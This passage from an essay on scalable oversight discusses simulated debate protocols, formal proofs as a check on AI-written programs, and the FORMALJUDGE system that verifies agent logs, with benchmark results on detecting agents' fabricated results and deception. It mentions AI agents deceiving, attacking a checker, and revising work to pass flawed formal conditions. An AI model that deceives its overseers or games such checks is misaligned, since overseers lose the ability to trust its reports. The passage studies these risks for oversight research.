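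This tested cooperation among agents whose proofs are always valid. It involved no judge and no deceptive agents. The researchers have only proposed using the technique for debate.

In their simplest proposal for debate, the graph's points are claims and its links represent how the judge thinks the claims bear on each other. Two debaters take turns revealing claims, and the judge calculates the probability of the disputed claim from those revealed so far. The correct answer is the probability the judge would calculate from the whole graph. For example, a judge who has heard about one favorable trial might give a drug an 80% chance of working. If the whole graph includes unfavorable trials that would lower the probability to 30%, the debate has left the judge's estimate 50 percentage points too high.

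That definition of the correct answer assumes that the judge's beliefs about how claims fit together are right. A judge with a mistaken idea of what makes a trial reliable would reach the wrong conclusion even after seeing everything, and the simulation would count it as correct. The simplest version also lets both debaters see the whole graph, so it can't produce an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater knows where the flaw is. The researchers suggest hiding parts of the graph from the debaters. They also propose a version with simulated experiments, each with a cost, in which the protocol determines which to run. That would at least represent the need to observe the world, which studies of proofs leave out.

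Whether the results carry over depends largely on whether the graphs resemble real arguments. The researchers used a standard type of random graph in which a few theorems have many links and most have few. They could adjust it to match Mathlib, but Mathlib generally keeps only one proof of each theorem and leaves out the useless results people find along the way. If a simulation contained no useless theorems, rewarding agents for any proof would look like a much better rule than it is.

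The researchers have proposed a good test of their method but haven't run it yet. They would check whether a simulation ranks debate protocols in the same order as experiments with real language models do. If the rankings agreed on small problems, we would have some reason to trust the simulation on larger ones, though the rankings could diverge as the problems grew.

### Formal checks on programs and agents

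Another way to reduce the need for transfer is to make more kinds of work formally checkable. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for this approach. Its supporters want AI systems to deliver each program with a proof that it meets a specification. The result of checking the proof would then not depend on whether the system that wrote the program was trustworthy, just as with a theorem checked by Lean's kernel.

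A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something the user needs. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and requirements for a banking system or a medical device are much harder to write down completely. In *VeriBench*, agents' theorems about programs seldom matched the ones that human curators had written. Supporters of scalable formal oversight consider better tools for writing specifications essential, but concede that nobody has come close to building them. They also acknowledge that an AI system could attack the checker, and that many tasks don't involve writing programs.

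Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, applied formal checks to the behavior of AI agents. Their system works in four stages.

1. A language model breaks the user's instructions into small questions about what the agent did.
2. Ordinary software reads the answers from the agent's log where it can, and the language model answers the rest.
3. The model writes the user's requirements as logical conditions in Dafny, a language for programs with formal specifications.
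4. Z3, an automated solver, determines whether the answers satisfy the conditions.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on an $800 budget and adds that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the system correctly rejects the booking.

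However, the formal condition in this example doesn't quite match the user's rule, because it requires the hotel stay to start on *or after* the day of arrival. A stay that started on March 18 would pass, although the traveler would have nowhere to sleep for two nights. The solver would apply the condition correctly and still give the wrong verdict, for the same reason that Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

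Zhou and colleagues compared the system with other ways of using the same judge, Claude Opus 4.5. These are the average accuracies across seven agents.

| Benchmark | Model judges alone | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behavior (Agent-SafetyBench) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Following users' requirements (VitaBench) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Detecting fabricated results (Deceivers) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

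In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model used the system to detect deception by 72-billion-parameter agents and was right more than 90% of the time. Without the system, judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. This is the kind of result scalable oversight research aims to produce, and the work was unrelated to proofs. Like *FaithSieve*, the system asks a language model many small questions instead of one large one, so that part of the method may well carry over from proofs to other work.

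The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the answer key is a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each of which read every log three times. The scores therefore measure agreement with a panel of language models, the kind of judge that Zhou and colleagues set out to replace. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge in the main comparison, yet on its own it agreed with the panel only 60–66% of the time. The verdicts may have depended heavily on what the researchers showed the models or how they questioned them. An answer key made by people, or by planting violations in the logs, would give much stronger evidence.

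Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from breaking down the user's instructions or extracting facts from the log. They describe translation between ordinary and formal language as "a problem that formal verification alone cannot resolve". Consistent with this, the gain was smallest on VitaBench, where many requirements are implicit.

Translation errors could become more serious if agents see the formal conditions. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents the conditions they had violated and let them try again, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. This feedback is useful if the conditions are right, but if they are wrong, an agent that revises its work until it passes could learn to meet the wrong conditions, for example by booking the hotel for March 18.

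### An experiment to measure transfer

An experimenter could test whether a method carries over by developing it on proofs and then using it unchanged on tasks that each lack a different feature of proofs.

| Task | What it lacks | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs caused by interactions between parts of a program | Steps that can be checked separately | Hidden tests |
| Judging literature reviews from which someone has removed contrary studies | An error with a location | The experimenter's record of what was removed |
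| Predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run | All the evidence on the page | The experiments, run afterward |
| Choosing between research plans | A definite right answer | Experts' preferences |

Suppose the method is debate. The experimenter would choose the instructions, the number of rounds and any training using only proofs with formal labels. The same judges would then work on each new task alone and with debate, with the same time limit and with different cases under each condition. The experimenter would also develop a separate version of debate for each task. The share of the benefit that carries over is

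(accuracy with debate developed on proofs − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with debate developed on the task − accuracy alone).

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time alone, 64% with the version of debate taken from proofs, and 70% with the version made for the task. Then 4 of the 10 points gained, or 40% of the benefit, carry over. If the version made for the task doesn't help either, the problem lies with debate itself, and the experiment can't measure transfer.

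The experiment would need many more cases than *TASTE* has. An experimenter needs about 350 cases per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. The schedule for *TASTE* required about 90 hours of researchers' time to produce 92 pairs. If 23% of the labels were wrong, and these errors were unrelated to the judges' errors, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 5.4, and the experimenter would need well over 1,000 cases per condition.

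It would therefore make sense to start with the programs, literature reviews and predictions, whose answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. The experimenter should also compare several methods, because a developer usually has to choose between them. If critique beat debate on proofs but did worse at predicting experiments, a developer who relied on the proof results would choose the wrong method for predictions, even if both methods still helped somewhat.
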